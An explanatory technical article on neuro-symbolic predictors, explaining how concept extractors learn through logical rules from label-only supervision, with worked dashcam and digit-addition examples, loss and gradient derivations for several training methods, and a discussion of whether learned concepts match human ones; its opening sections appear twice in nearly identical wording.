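# Indirect supervision in neuro-symbolic systems: do networks trained through a logical reasoner learn interpretable concepts?

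## A neural network that feeds a logical reasoner

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to named variables. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes on examples. Such networks recognise patterns in images, sound and text very well. But an engineer has no obvious way to write a traffic law into a network, and nothing in the network rules out an output that breaks the law. Logic programs, by contrast, apply written rules exactly, and a person can follow each step, but they can't use a photograph until something turns it into facts. *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures* (Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many ways researchers have combined the two.

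In a common neuro-symbolic design, a neural network called the *concept extractor* maps raw input to probabilities for a few *concepts*. These are discrete variables with human-readable names, such as "pedestrian present" or "this digit is a 4". A *reasoner* then applies *rules*, which are logical statements usually written by hand, to derive the *label*, the final decision or answer. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call the combined system a neuro-symbolic predictor in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

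### From a dashcam image to a decision

Take a car that has to decide whether to stop. The input is one frame from a dashboard camera. There are three concepts, each either true or false of the frame: red light, green light, pedestrian. The rule is that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian:

$$\text{stop} \Leftrightarrow (\text{red light} \lor \text{pedestrian})$$

In the worked example that Marconato and colleagues give, the extractor looks at a frame and outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The network has no output for "stop". That comes from the rule, and if the reasoner works with probabilities and treats the concepts as independent, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

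| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three rows that end in "stop" add up to 0.92, so the car stops. (Other designs combine the probabilities differently, but they all give the same result as ordinary logic when the extractor assigns every concept a probability of 0 or 1.) The 0.1 for the green light isn't in the sum because the rule doesn't include green lights, so the extractor could output any number for that concept without changing the decision.

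The example is a cut-down version of a real dataset, BDD-OIA, which *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* introduced in 2020.

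## A neural network that feeds a logical reasoner

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to named variables. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes on examples. Neural networks recognise patterns in images, sound and text very well, but an engineer who wants one to respect a traffic law has no obvious place to write the law down, and nothing in the network rules out an output that breaks it. Logic programs apply written rules exactly, and a person can follow each step, but they cannot use a photograph until something turns it into facts. *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures* (Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many ways researchers have combined the two.

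In one common arrangement, a neural network called the *concept extractor* takes in the raw input and outputs probabilities for a handful of *concepts*. A concept is a discrete variable with a human-readable name, such as "pedestrian present" or "this digit is a 4". A *reasoner* then applies *rules*, logical statements that people usually write by hand, to derive the *label*, which is the final decision or answer. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call the whole system a neuro-symbolic predictor.

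### From a dashcam image to a decision

Take a car that has to decide whether to stop. The input is one frame from a dashboard camera. There are three concepts, each either true or false of the frame: red light, green light, pedestrian. The rule is that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian:

$$\text{stop} \Leftrightarrow (\text{red light} \lor \text{pedestrian})$$

In the worked example that Marconato and colleagues give, the extractor processes a frame and outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The network has no output for "stop". That comes from the rule, and if the reasoner works with probabilities and treats the concepts as independent, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

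| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three rows that end in "stop" add up to 0.92, so the car stops. (Other designs combine the probabilities differently, but the main ones all give the same result as ordinary logic once the extractor is certain of every concept.) The sum doesn't use the 0.1 for the green light because the rule doesn't include green lights. The extractor could output any number for that concept without changing the decision.

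The example is simplified from BDD-OIA, a real dataset introduced in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The full dataset has four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and 21 categories of explanation for them. The list in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) includes "Traffic light is green", "Traffic light is red" and "Obstacle: person", which correspond to the three concepts above. Other categories include solid lines and obstacles in the left lane. The neuro-symbolic experiments in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) use the full version, treating all 21 explanations as binary concepts and adding rules for turning.

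The three-concept version is a drastic simplification because it ignores the difference between "obstacle: person" and the broader concept "person somewhere in the picture". An average BDD-OIA image contains 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, many of them at the side of the street, where they give a driver no reason to react. The simplified version is still useful because the whole rule fits in one line.

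### Adding handwritten digits

The other standard example, now known as MNIST-Addition, is more artificial and easier to analyse. It was one of the test problems in *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a programming language that lets a logic program call neural networks. MNIST is a widely used collection of images of handwritten digits. Each input is a pair of these images, the concepts are the two digits, and the label is their sum, so an image of a 4 next to an image of a 5 has the label 9.

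The rule here is addition. The program runs the same digit classifier on two images and adds the results. If the classifier outputs 2 and 3 with certainty, the answer is 5, whatever the images show. Training adjusts only the classifier, and the training labels give the sum for each pair of images but not the individual digits.

Some sums reveal more about the digits than others. Of the 19 possible sums, 0 can only come from two zeros and 18 only from two nines, but 9 can come from ten ordered pairs, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). For most training examples, the label therefore narrows down the digits without determining them, and anything else the classifier learns about individual digits must come from combining evidence across many pairs.

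Both examples come with annotations that real applications usually lack. MNIST includes the correct digit for every image, and BDD-OIA includes the explanations as well as the actions. Researchers can leave the digits and explanations out of training and then use them to check what the extractor has learned.

### Why the concepts go unannotated

The extractor could instead be trained directly on annotated concepts. The usual objection is the amount of labelling this requires. BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images. Labelling four actions per image takes about 64,000 yes-or-no judgements, while labelling 21 concepts per image takes about 338,000. Driving is an easy case, since any adult can spot a red light. Roth (2017), in *Incidental Supervision*, describes language tasks in which an expert may need five minutes to annotate a single example. He adds that annotation is sometimes impossible because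 nobody has a clear definition of the intermediate representation, even though everyone can recognise a correct outcome.

Decision labels tend to be easier to collect than concept labels. Earlier work on driving used the driver's chosen action as the prediction target, although *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* objects that this wrongly implies that no other action was possible.

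Most neuro-symbolic predictors learn from labels alone. In this *indirect supervision*, the concept extractor is trained on the final labels, through the rules, with no annotation of the concepts. Feldstein and colleagues contrast it with direct supervision, where the network itself outputs the answer and is trained on labels for that output, and the logic only provides extra correction. Under indirect supervision, the network improves only insofar as its concepts lead the reasoner to the right label. If the label is "stop", a red light or a stop sign would explain it, but a green light would not.

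A label can give the network very little information about what it has to learn. Feldstein and colleagues borrow an example in which the input is a picture of a chessboard, the rules are the rules of chess, and the label records only whether the black king is safe, in a draw or mated. The network has to learn to recognise the pieces from these labels. If the label is "mate", any arrangement of pieces that mates the black king is an acceptable output.

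The phrase "indirect supervision" has a history in research on language, much of it by Dan Roth and his collaborators. *Structured Output Learning with Indirect Supervision* (Chang, Srikumar and colleagues, 2010) uses it in a slightly different sense. A hard annotation task often has a related yes-or-no question that is easy to answer. Marking the parts of a car in a photograph takes effort, while saying whether the photograph contains a car takes almost none, and the two tasks are related because only a photograph of a car will have car parts in the right places. One experiment matched the letters of a name in English with those in Hebrew, and the related question was whether two words name the same thing. With ten annotated alignments, adding 8,000 yes-or-no examples raised the F1 score from 72.9 to 80.0 out of 100. With 80 annotated alignments, the gain was less than one point, from 88.6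 to 89.4.

Those experiments always kept some direct annotation, if only ten examples. Neuro-symbolic training usually keeps none, which makes it closer to what Roth calls response driven learning. His example is a program that translates an English question into a formal database query. A teacher who cannot read the query language can still say whether the answer was the expected one, and the program learns from that verdict. Roth raised the difficulty himself: can such weak feedback support recovery of the intended meaning representation, or only of right answers? Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, later put the setting in general mathematical form. For them the supervision can be any observed variable that carries some information about the one to be learned. (What they call the true label is, in the vocabulary used here, the concept.)

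### What the design is supposed to deliver

Marconato and colleagues credit neuro-symbolic predictors with accuracy, decisions that obey the rules, reusable concepts, and explanations that people can read.

Early evidence on accuracy comes from the digit task. Manhaeve and colleagues compared their system with a conventional network that assigned each pair of images directly to one of the 19 sums. Their system was more accurate and learned faster. For a fairer comparison, they also tested a network that processed the two images separately with shared parameters. It did better than the first network but was still slower to learn and less accurate than their system, which had the rule of addition built in. This seems unsurprising, since the conventional networks had to learn addition from examples.

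The final output comes from the logic program, so a hard constraint in the program binds the whole system. Designs that use the rules only during training give a weaker assurance. However, the constraint governs only the relation between the decision and the *predicted* concepts. Suppose a child is on the crossing, but the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01. If there is no red light either, the reasoner outputs "go", which complies with the rule given the predicted concepts.

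Reuse means keeping the trained extractor and changing the rules around it. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a system on sums of single digits, then changed its program slightly so that it could add three-digit numbers without further training. Accuracy fell somewhat because errors on individual digits compound, but the system could do a task that the conventional network could not do at all. Similarly, a pedestrian detector trained with one set of traffic rules might work with another, or help engineers check whether a car always stops for pedestrians.

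The concepts and the rule together give a readable explanation, such as "the car stopped because there was a red light." A person can inspect the predicted concepts and follow the inference from them to the decision. Feldstein and colleagues write that the reasoning step can be inspected, but that the network in front of it is as opaque as any other neural network.

Of the four, only accuracy can be measured directly against the labels, and formal compliance with the rules holds whatever the concepts stand for. Marconato and colleagues point out that reuse and explanation, however, both depend on the concepts meaning what their names say. If the variable called "red light" really responds to something else, then "I stopped because of a red light" is a false statement about the street, and a new rule that mentions red lights will be applied to the wrong thing. The example of the child on the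 crossing suggests that the practical value of following the rules also depends on the concepts having the right meanings, even if the formal guarantee does not.

### Names and what they refer to

This is a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how the symbols in a formal system can have meanings of their own, rather than only the meanings given to them by the people who interpret the system. Someone who tries to learn a foreign language using only a dictionary written in that language will go from one unknown word to the next without learning what any of them refers to. At some point, symbols have to be connected to what they refer to by something other than more symbols.

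In a neuro-symbolic predictor, only the concept extractor links the token "red light" to coloured lamps on poles. The reasoner would make the same derivations if "red light" were renamed "c2" throughout the rules. Under indirect supervision, the extractor is trained without labels showing which lamps are red lights. Marconato and colleagues suspect that this is easy to overlook, because people who write logic programs are used to names and meanings matching by construction. When a network supplies a predicate's values, the programmer still chooses its name, but training determines what the name refers to.

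A classifier that produces correct sums for thousands of different pairs of handwritten digits must apparently read the digits, and the success with three-digit numbers suggests that it does. The driving rule is less reassuring because it gives the same decision for a red light as for a pedestrian, so a network could confuse the two and still decide correctly. The rule also does not use the green light at all. It is therefore unclear whether a network that makes the right decisions must have learned the right concepts.

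## How labels on the final decision train the network

Training software measures a network's errors with a number called the *loss*. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of those rates of change. Gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, which ordinary arithmetic does not provide. For example, if a classifier assigns the digits 1 and 2 to a pair of images whose sum is labeled 2, the answer 3 is wrong, and a tiny change to the parameters leaves it exactly as wrong. Logic solvers have the same problem, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* that inserting one into a neural network destroys the smoothness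 that training relies on.

Researchers have mostly used four ways around this, and all four can be illustrated with a simplified version of digit addition that uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. At some point in training, the network assigns image A probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and assigns image B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The label is the sum of the two digits, which is 2.

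### DeepProbLog: adding up the explanations

DeepProbLog computes the probability that the rules give the correct label. Three pairs of digits add up to 2, and each is a possible explanation of the label:

| Digits of A and B | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.1 |

The total is 0.30, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 1.20. If the three pairs had a total probability of 1, the loss would be zero. In general form:

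$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\,\models\, K} p_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPL}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $K$ the rules and $\theta$ the network's parameters. $D$ is the training set and $|D|$ the number of examples in it. Each $c$ is one complete assignment of values to the concepts, in this case a pair of digits, and $(c,y)\models K$ means that $c$ and $y$ together satisfy the rules. (When the rules allow several labels for the same concepts, the formula also needs a normalising constant. Addition allows only one.)

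*On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) explains that ProbLog, the probabilistic language underneath DeepProbLog, treats separate facts as independent. "A is a 0" and "A is a 1" could then both be true, so the programmer has to state that an image shows exactly one digit. A construct called an annotated disjunction does this by making the facts mutually exclusive. Without it, the total in the example would be 0.27 instead of 0.30, because the three explanations could overlap.

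The loss now has to reach the network. For each digit, the last layer of the classifier produces a raw score, or *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, split the gradient into three factors with the chain rule of calculus:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}\,\sum_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta_k}$$

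The first factor is the effect of the label's probability $P$ on the loss, which is −1/0.30 in the example. The second is the effect of each digit probability $p_i$ on $P$. For "A is a 0" it is 0.6, since that digit yields the right sum only if B is a 2. The third is the effect of each network parameter on the digit probabilities, which standard neural network software already computes. Multiplying everything out as far as the logits gives a simple result. Gradient descent moves the logit $z_d$ of digit $d$ in proportion to

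$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_d} = r_d - p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the current probability of the digit and $r_d$ is the share of the total that belongs to explanations containing it. For image A, the shares are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the logits receive pushes of +0.2, 0 and −0.2. For image B, the pushes are 0, +0.2 and −0.2.

If someone had annotated image A, the formula would be the same, except that $r_d$ would be 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Indirect supervision replaces this annotation with the network's own prediction, restricted to the pairs that fit the label and rescaled to add up to 1.

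### Semantic Loss: the same sum as a penalty

Xu and colleagues proposed a penalty, the Semantic Loss, for any network whose outputs should satisfy a logical constraint. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds when each output takes its value at random according to the network's probabilities. They listed the properties that such a penalty should have and proved that only this function has all of them, up to a constant multiplier. One property is that making a constraint stricter never lowers the penalty, so two logically equivalent ways of writing a constraint always incur the same penalty.

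To build a neuro-symbolic predictor with it, researchers give the network two sets of outputs. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) calls this arrangement logic in the loss. One "head" of the network predicts the digits and the other predicts the sum directly. The training objective, in the form given by Marconato and colleagues in their 2026 overview, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\,\ell\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big) \;-\; \mu \log \sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\,\models\, K} p_\theta(c \mid x)\Big]$$

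where $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss on the directly predicted label and $\mu$ is a positive weight. The second term is DeepProbLog's loss again. In the example it is 1.20, and the digit logits receive the same pushes, multiplied by $\mu$. If the other head gives the sum 2 a probability of, say, 0.25, its own loss is 1.39, and with $\mu = 1$ the total is 2.59.

The penalty uses the true label, not the directly predicted sum, so the two heads influence each other only through the layers they share. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative design in which the label classifier takes the concepts as its input, which gives the ordinary label loss a second route to the concept extractor.

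### Logic Tensor Networks: degrees of truth

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, replaced true and false with truth values anywhere between 0 and 1. In this kind of logic, known as fuzzy logic, arithmetic operations take the place of "and" and "or". The usual choice for Logic Tensor Networks is

$$a \text{ and } b \;\to\; ab, \qquad a \text{ or } b \;\to\; a + b - ab$$

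and the second operation is called the probabilistic sum. Applying the operations throughout the rules produces a function $\mathcal{T}_K$ that measures how well the predicted concepts and the true label satisfy them, from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average shortfall:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LTN}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{T}_K\big(p_\theta(C \mid x),\, y\big)$$

with $p_\theta(C \mid x)$ standing for the extractor's probabilities for all the concepts. For addition, the constraint in *logLTN* (2023) states that there exist digits which add up to the label and which the images show. "There exist" can be read as a long "or" over the three pairs. Then 0.12 or 0.15 gives 0.252, and adding the last pair, with 0.03, gives about 0.27. The loss is 0.73.

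The correct probability is 0.30. The probabilistic sum gives 0.27 because it subtracts an overlap between the pairs, as though A could be a 0 and a 1 at once. A ProbLog program without the annotated disjunction would also produce 0.27. The error is small here, and the pushes on A's logits have the same pattern as before: about +0.05, 0 and −0.05. They are smaller mainly because this loss has no logarithm, so the gradient is not divided by 0.30.

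A more serious difficulty is that rules that mean the same thing can have different fuzzy truth values. If "A is a 1" has a truth value of 0.5, then "A is a 1 or A is a 1" has a value of 0.75. Xu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried two reasonable fuzzy encodings of "exactly one of these outputs is true". The first had a value of 1 whatever the network predicted, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

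The 0.27 comes from one common choice of operators, and others behave differently. *NeuPSL* (2022) stresses that the modeller has many to choose from, including several ways of averaging over examples. The experiments in a later paper, also titled *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), use a version of the product operators adjusted for stability.

### Abductive Learning: repairing the prediction

Abduction is reasoning backwards from an outcome to something that would explain it. Abductive Learning takes the most probable concepts, checks them against the label, and if they don't fit, looks for the smallest change that makes them fit. It then trains the network on the repaired concepts as though a person had annotated them. Marconato and colleagues write the repair as

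$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'} \, d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{subject to } (c', y) \models K$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the extractor's most probable combination of concepts, $d$ is some measure of distance and $\hat{c}$ is the repaired version. The loss is the usual one for annotated data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ABL}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(\hat{c} \mid x)$$

In the example, the most probable digits are 1 for A and 2 for B, which add up to 3. The distance here is the number of digits changed. Changing A to 0 gives (0, 2), and changing B to 1 gives (1, 1), so both pairs are at distance 1, while (2, 0) is at distance 2. If the system breaks the tie by probability, it picks (1, 1), which has probability 0.15, over (0, 2), which has probability 0.12. The loss is then the negative logarithm of 0.15, or 1.90.

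The rules never need to be differentiable, since the solver runs outside the gradient calculation. An existing logic program can do the job unchanged. The network, however, receives a much blunter message:

| Method | Push on A's logits (0, 1, 2) | Push on B's logits (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | +0.20, 0, −0.20 | 0, +0.20, −0.20 |
| Semantic Loss, with μ = 1 | +0.20, 0, −0.20 | 0, +0.20, −0.20 |
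| Logic Tensor Networks | +0.05, 0, −0.05 | 0, +0.05, −0.05 |
| Abductive Learning | −0.20, +0.50, −0.30 | −0.10, +0.70, −0.60 |

DeepProbLog raises the score for "A is a 0" because (0, 2) is a fairly probable explanation. Abductive Learning lowers the score by the same amount because it chose another explanation that was slightly more probable than (0, 2).

### Early predictions reinforce themselves

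None of these calculations used the images' actual digits. The pushes are the same whether A is a 0 and B is a 2 or both are 1s. The label rules out six of the nine possible pairs, and the network's current probabilities determine how much weight each of the other three gets.

Repeating the DeepProbLog update widens the lead of the pair that started ahead. Suppose the logits could move freely, by the amounts in the table at the first step and by recalculated amounts at each later step. The first step is slightly odd, since it favours a 0 for A and a 1 for B, which don't add up to 2. But after three steps, the probability of the label has risen from 0.30 to 0.41, and the share of (1, 1) has grown from 0.50 to 0.71. If the network had instead started with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for image A, (0, 2) would have been ahead, with 0.18 against 0.12, and repeating the update would have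 led to (0, 2).

The effect is clearest in Abductive Learning, which makes the smallest repair needed for the predicted digits to fit the label. Once the network predicts (1, 1), which already fits, the system changes nothing and trains the network on its own output.

The same happens with the driving rule. In the dashcam example, the probabilities were 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.92 for "stop". If the label is "stop", the share for the red light is 0.9/0.92, or about 0.98, and the share for the pedestrian is 0.2/0.92, or about 0.22, so the pushes are +0.08 and +0.02. Even if the frame shows a pedestrian under a green light, training raises the score for a red light four or five times as much as the score for a pedestrian. The green light gets no push. A frame labelled "go" is more informative, because it rules out both a red light and a pedestrian, just as direct annotations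 would.

Extractors that predict each concept independently also push the network towards a single explanation. Suppose the correct sum is 2, and a network has narrowed the digits down to (0, 2) or (2, 0) and gives each image a probability of one half for 0 and one half for 2. Because the predictions are independent, (0, 0) and (2, 2) also get some probability, and the chance of the correct sum is only 0.5. Marconato and colleagues noted in a 2023 paper that, in general, DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss in their standard forms cannot represent such a mixture of explanations. The loss falls to zero only if the network gives all its probability to one explanation.

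Self-reinforcement is useful when early predictions are mostly right. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 100 annotated handwritten digits and thousands of unannotated ones. For the unannotated digits, they added a Semantic Loss for the constraint that each image shows exactly one digit. The constraint doesn't specify which digit, so it can only reward a confident choice, yet accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. They warn that they would not expect such gains without a strong supervised model to start from. A network trained purely by indirect supervision has no annotated digits to give it that start.

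Looking at a single pair of images also makes the problem seem worse than it is. In real training, one classifier handles every image, so a change that lowers the loss on one pair can raise it on another. A pair labelled 0 must contain two zeros, so its label is as informative as labelling each image. Once the network can recognise zeros, a pair labelled 1 that contains a zero must also contain a one. How many digits the network can learn this way depends on the rules and the training examples.

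### The cost of considering every explanation

DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss sum over every combination of concepts that fits the label. Two digits have only 100 possible combinations, but the 21 yes-or-no concepts of the full driving dataset have about 2.1 million per image. Marconato and colleagues point out that the general problem, called weighted model counting, has no known efficient algorithm.

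*Knowledge compilation* makes many practical cases manageable by rewriting the rules before training. If a car has to stop for any one of 21 hazards, a table of all the combinations would have 2.1 million rows. Compilation reorganises the rule into a series of cases: the first hazard is present, or it is absent and the second is present, or both are absent and the third is present, and so on. With only a red light and a pedestrian, this gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, the same answer as the four-row table. Each extra hazard adds a couple of arithmetic operations instead of doubling the table.

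The shortcut works because the compiled formula has two properties. The alternatives joined by "or" are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The parts joined by "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied if the concepts are independent. Fuzzy logic applies its operators to the rules as written, without first ensuring that either property holds.

Manhaeve and colleagues describe four steps in the 2019 paper:

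1. The program keeps only the rules and facts that matter for the question at hand. For a sum of 1, it drops every digit above 1.
2. It turns them into a single logical formula.
3. A compiler rewrites the formula into a form with the two properties.
4. Every "or" becomes an addition and every "and" a multiplication. The result is an *arithmetic circuit*, with the network's probabilities as its inputs.

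The same circuit supplies the gradients. Instead of plain numbers, DeepProbLog passes pairs through it, each consisting of a probability and its rates of change. Pairs add component by component, and they multiply by the product rule of calculus:

$$(a, a') \otimes (b, b') = (ab,\; b\,a' + a\,b')$$

For the stop rule, the output is the probability 0.92, along with the rates at which it changes with the probability of a red light (0.8) and of a pedestrian (0.1). Xu and colleagues compute gradients with a second pass through the circuit, which takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

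Compilation usually takes longer than evaluation. For single-digit addition, Manhaeve and colleagues report an average of 0.01 seconds per example for the first three steps and 0.002 seconds for running the network and the circuit. For a simplified poker game, their largest program, the figures are 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. But the circuit depends only on the rules and the label, so the system can store it and insert new probabilities each time. The whole single-digit dataset needs 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

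The way the programmer writes the rules also affects the running time. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* compares two programs for adding two-digit numbers. The original calculates a probability for each of the 199 possible sums, while a version that carries digits from column to column needs only 22 probabilities. With probabilistic logic, such a rewrite doesn't change the answer.

Some rules, however, have no compact circuit, which makes the exact methods slow or unusable. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision*, object to running any computationally heavy solver inside the training loop. They instead store the rules as matrices and replace the solver with matrix arithmetic. Digit addition, for example, is written out as 100 rules, one per pair of digits.

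Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning avoid the full sum. Logic Tensor Networks evaluate a fuzzy formula in time proportional to its length, but the formula can be long. For example, there are 100 explanations when two two-digit numbers add up to 99. Abductive Learning needs only one explanation per example, but it has to search for it, and the search can be large when many concepts would have to change together.

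### Where training gets stuck

A *local optimum* is a setting of the parameters that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues consider Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning more prone to local optima than the probabilistic methods. The example suggests why Abductive Learning is. Its repair discarded (0, 2), an explanation almost as probable as the one it chose, and trained the network against it. DeepProbLog would have kept (0, 2) as a candidate for a while. Fuzzy logic has a different weakness, which is that for some rules, the predictions with the highest degree of satisfaction do not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the original rules.

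Probabilistic training can stall too. If the network gives all three digits equal probability for both images, a label of 2 doesn't change it, because the three explanations each have a share of one third, every $r_d$ equals $p_d$, and every push is zero. A label of 0 or 1 would break the tie, but some tasks have no such label. Manhaeve and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of two coins, labelled only by whether the coins showed the same side or different sides. When both networks output one half, neither label changes them. In 56 of 100 runs without extra annotation, the system found no solution. Ties may be only part of the reason, since random starting values rarely produce an exact tie and the networks also had to separate the two coins in the picture.

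The methods differ more in how they reach a solution than in which solutions they can reach. Marconato and colleagues (2023) prove that DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same perfect solutions among extractors that are certain of every concept, including solutions with the wrong concepts.

### Whether the rules still bind after training

At test time, DeepProbLog still uses the reasoner and outputs the most probable label. A label has probability zero if it contradicts the rules for every possible combination of concepts. Abductive Learning also applies the rules at test time, but only to the single most probable set of concepts.

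These two procedures can disagree. Suppose both images have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for the digits 0, 1 and 2. The most probable digit for each image is 0, so Abductive Learning answers 0. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the explanations for each sum and answers 2, which has a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.16 for a sum of 0. This answer follows from the rules and the full set of probabilities, but it would look like an arithmetic error, 0 + 0 = 2, to someone who looked only at the most probable digit for each image.

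Logic Tensor Networks also start from the most probable concepts, then choose the label that best satisfies the rules. Marconato and colleagues warn that the output can still be inconsistent if those concepts break a rule. For instance, a driving system might predict both a red and a green light when the rules forbid that combination.

With the Semantic Loss, the rules are used only during training. The network then predicts the label directly, which is fast and saves the memory that the circuit would occupy, but nothing prevents the digit head from predicting 1 and 2 while the other head predicts 4. Xu and colleagues trained a network to draw the shortest path between two points on a small grid, with the correct path as the label. Adding a Semantic Loss that penalized invalid paths raised the proportion of valid paths on test examples from 7% to 70%, which left 30% still breaking the rule.

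## What it means for a learned concept to match a human one

The training methods described so far all adjust the extractor until its concepts lead to the right label. Whether those concepts are also right depends on the standard, and researchers usually use the *true concepts*, the values that a person applying the intended meanings would assign to the input.

### The concept map

The *concept map* is a function from true concept values to learned ones. Write $g$ for the true values of all the concepts in an input, and $f(x)$ for the extractor's output, a probability distribution over combinations of concept values. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues define the map by averaging the output over all inputs that share the same true concepts:

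$$\alpha_f(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)]$$

If the extractor outputs the correct combination for 90% of the frames that show a red light, no green light and no pedestrian, and "pedestrian only" for the other 10%, the map turns the true combination into a 90–10 mixture of the two. If the map is the identity, meaning it returns every combination unchanged, the extractor has learned every concept as intended.

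Because a concept map is an average, different extractors can have the same one. One extractor might give every handwritten 7 a probability of one half for 7 and one half for 1. Another might output 7 with certainty for sevens with a crossbar and 1 for sevens without. If half the sevens have a crossbar, both extractors have the same concept map. This ambiguity disappears when the map is certain, because an average of probabilities can only be 1 if practically all of them are 1. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that certain maps correspond one-to-one to extractors that are certain of every concept and give the same output for all inputs with the same true concepts. Much of the theory can therefore use a finite table instead of pixels. The table has ten rows for a shared digit classifier, one per digit, and a hundred for a network that processes both images together, one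 per pair of digits.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

The identity is a strict standard, and people who call a concept interpretable often mean something weaker. They may mean that the concept matches its name, or that it has some meaning a person would recognise, perhaps under another name. Or they may mean that a consistent renaming would turn the learned concepts into human ones, or that the output carries no information beyond the concept itself. A learned concept can have some of these properties without the others.

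Suppose a classifier outputs 8 for every 3 and 3 for every 8. Both names are wrong, but both outputs have a clear meaning, and exchanging the two names repairs everything. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, count such a classifier's concepts as matching the intended ones. Their condition is

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g)$$

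where $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts and $\psi$ applies a separate reversible change to the values of each one. Swapping 3 and 8 is a reversible change of values. So is a "red light" variable that is on exactly when there is no red light.

The reordering also covers another case that the 2026 overview describes. Someone who writes a program for adding two digits will probably name one group of variables for the left digit and another for the right. A network that processes both images together could represent the right digit perfectly in the first group and the left digit perfectly in the second, and every sum would still be correct. A shared classifier cannot make this swap because it processes one image at a time.

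With a few annotated examples, a standard algorithm called Hungarian matching can find the one-to-one pairing of learned and human concepts that agrees best, and the outputs can be renamed accordingly. Bortolotti and colleagues also require the step from concepts to label to undo this renaming, which is natural in the systems they study because those systems learn that step too. Handwritten rules, however, already use the human names, so if the outputs for 3 and 8 are swapped, the reasoner will apply any rule about 3s to images of 8s until someone corrects the swap.

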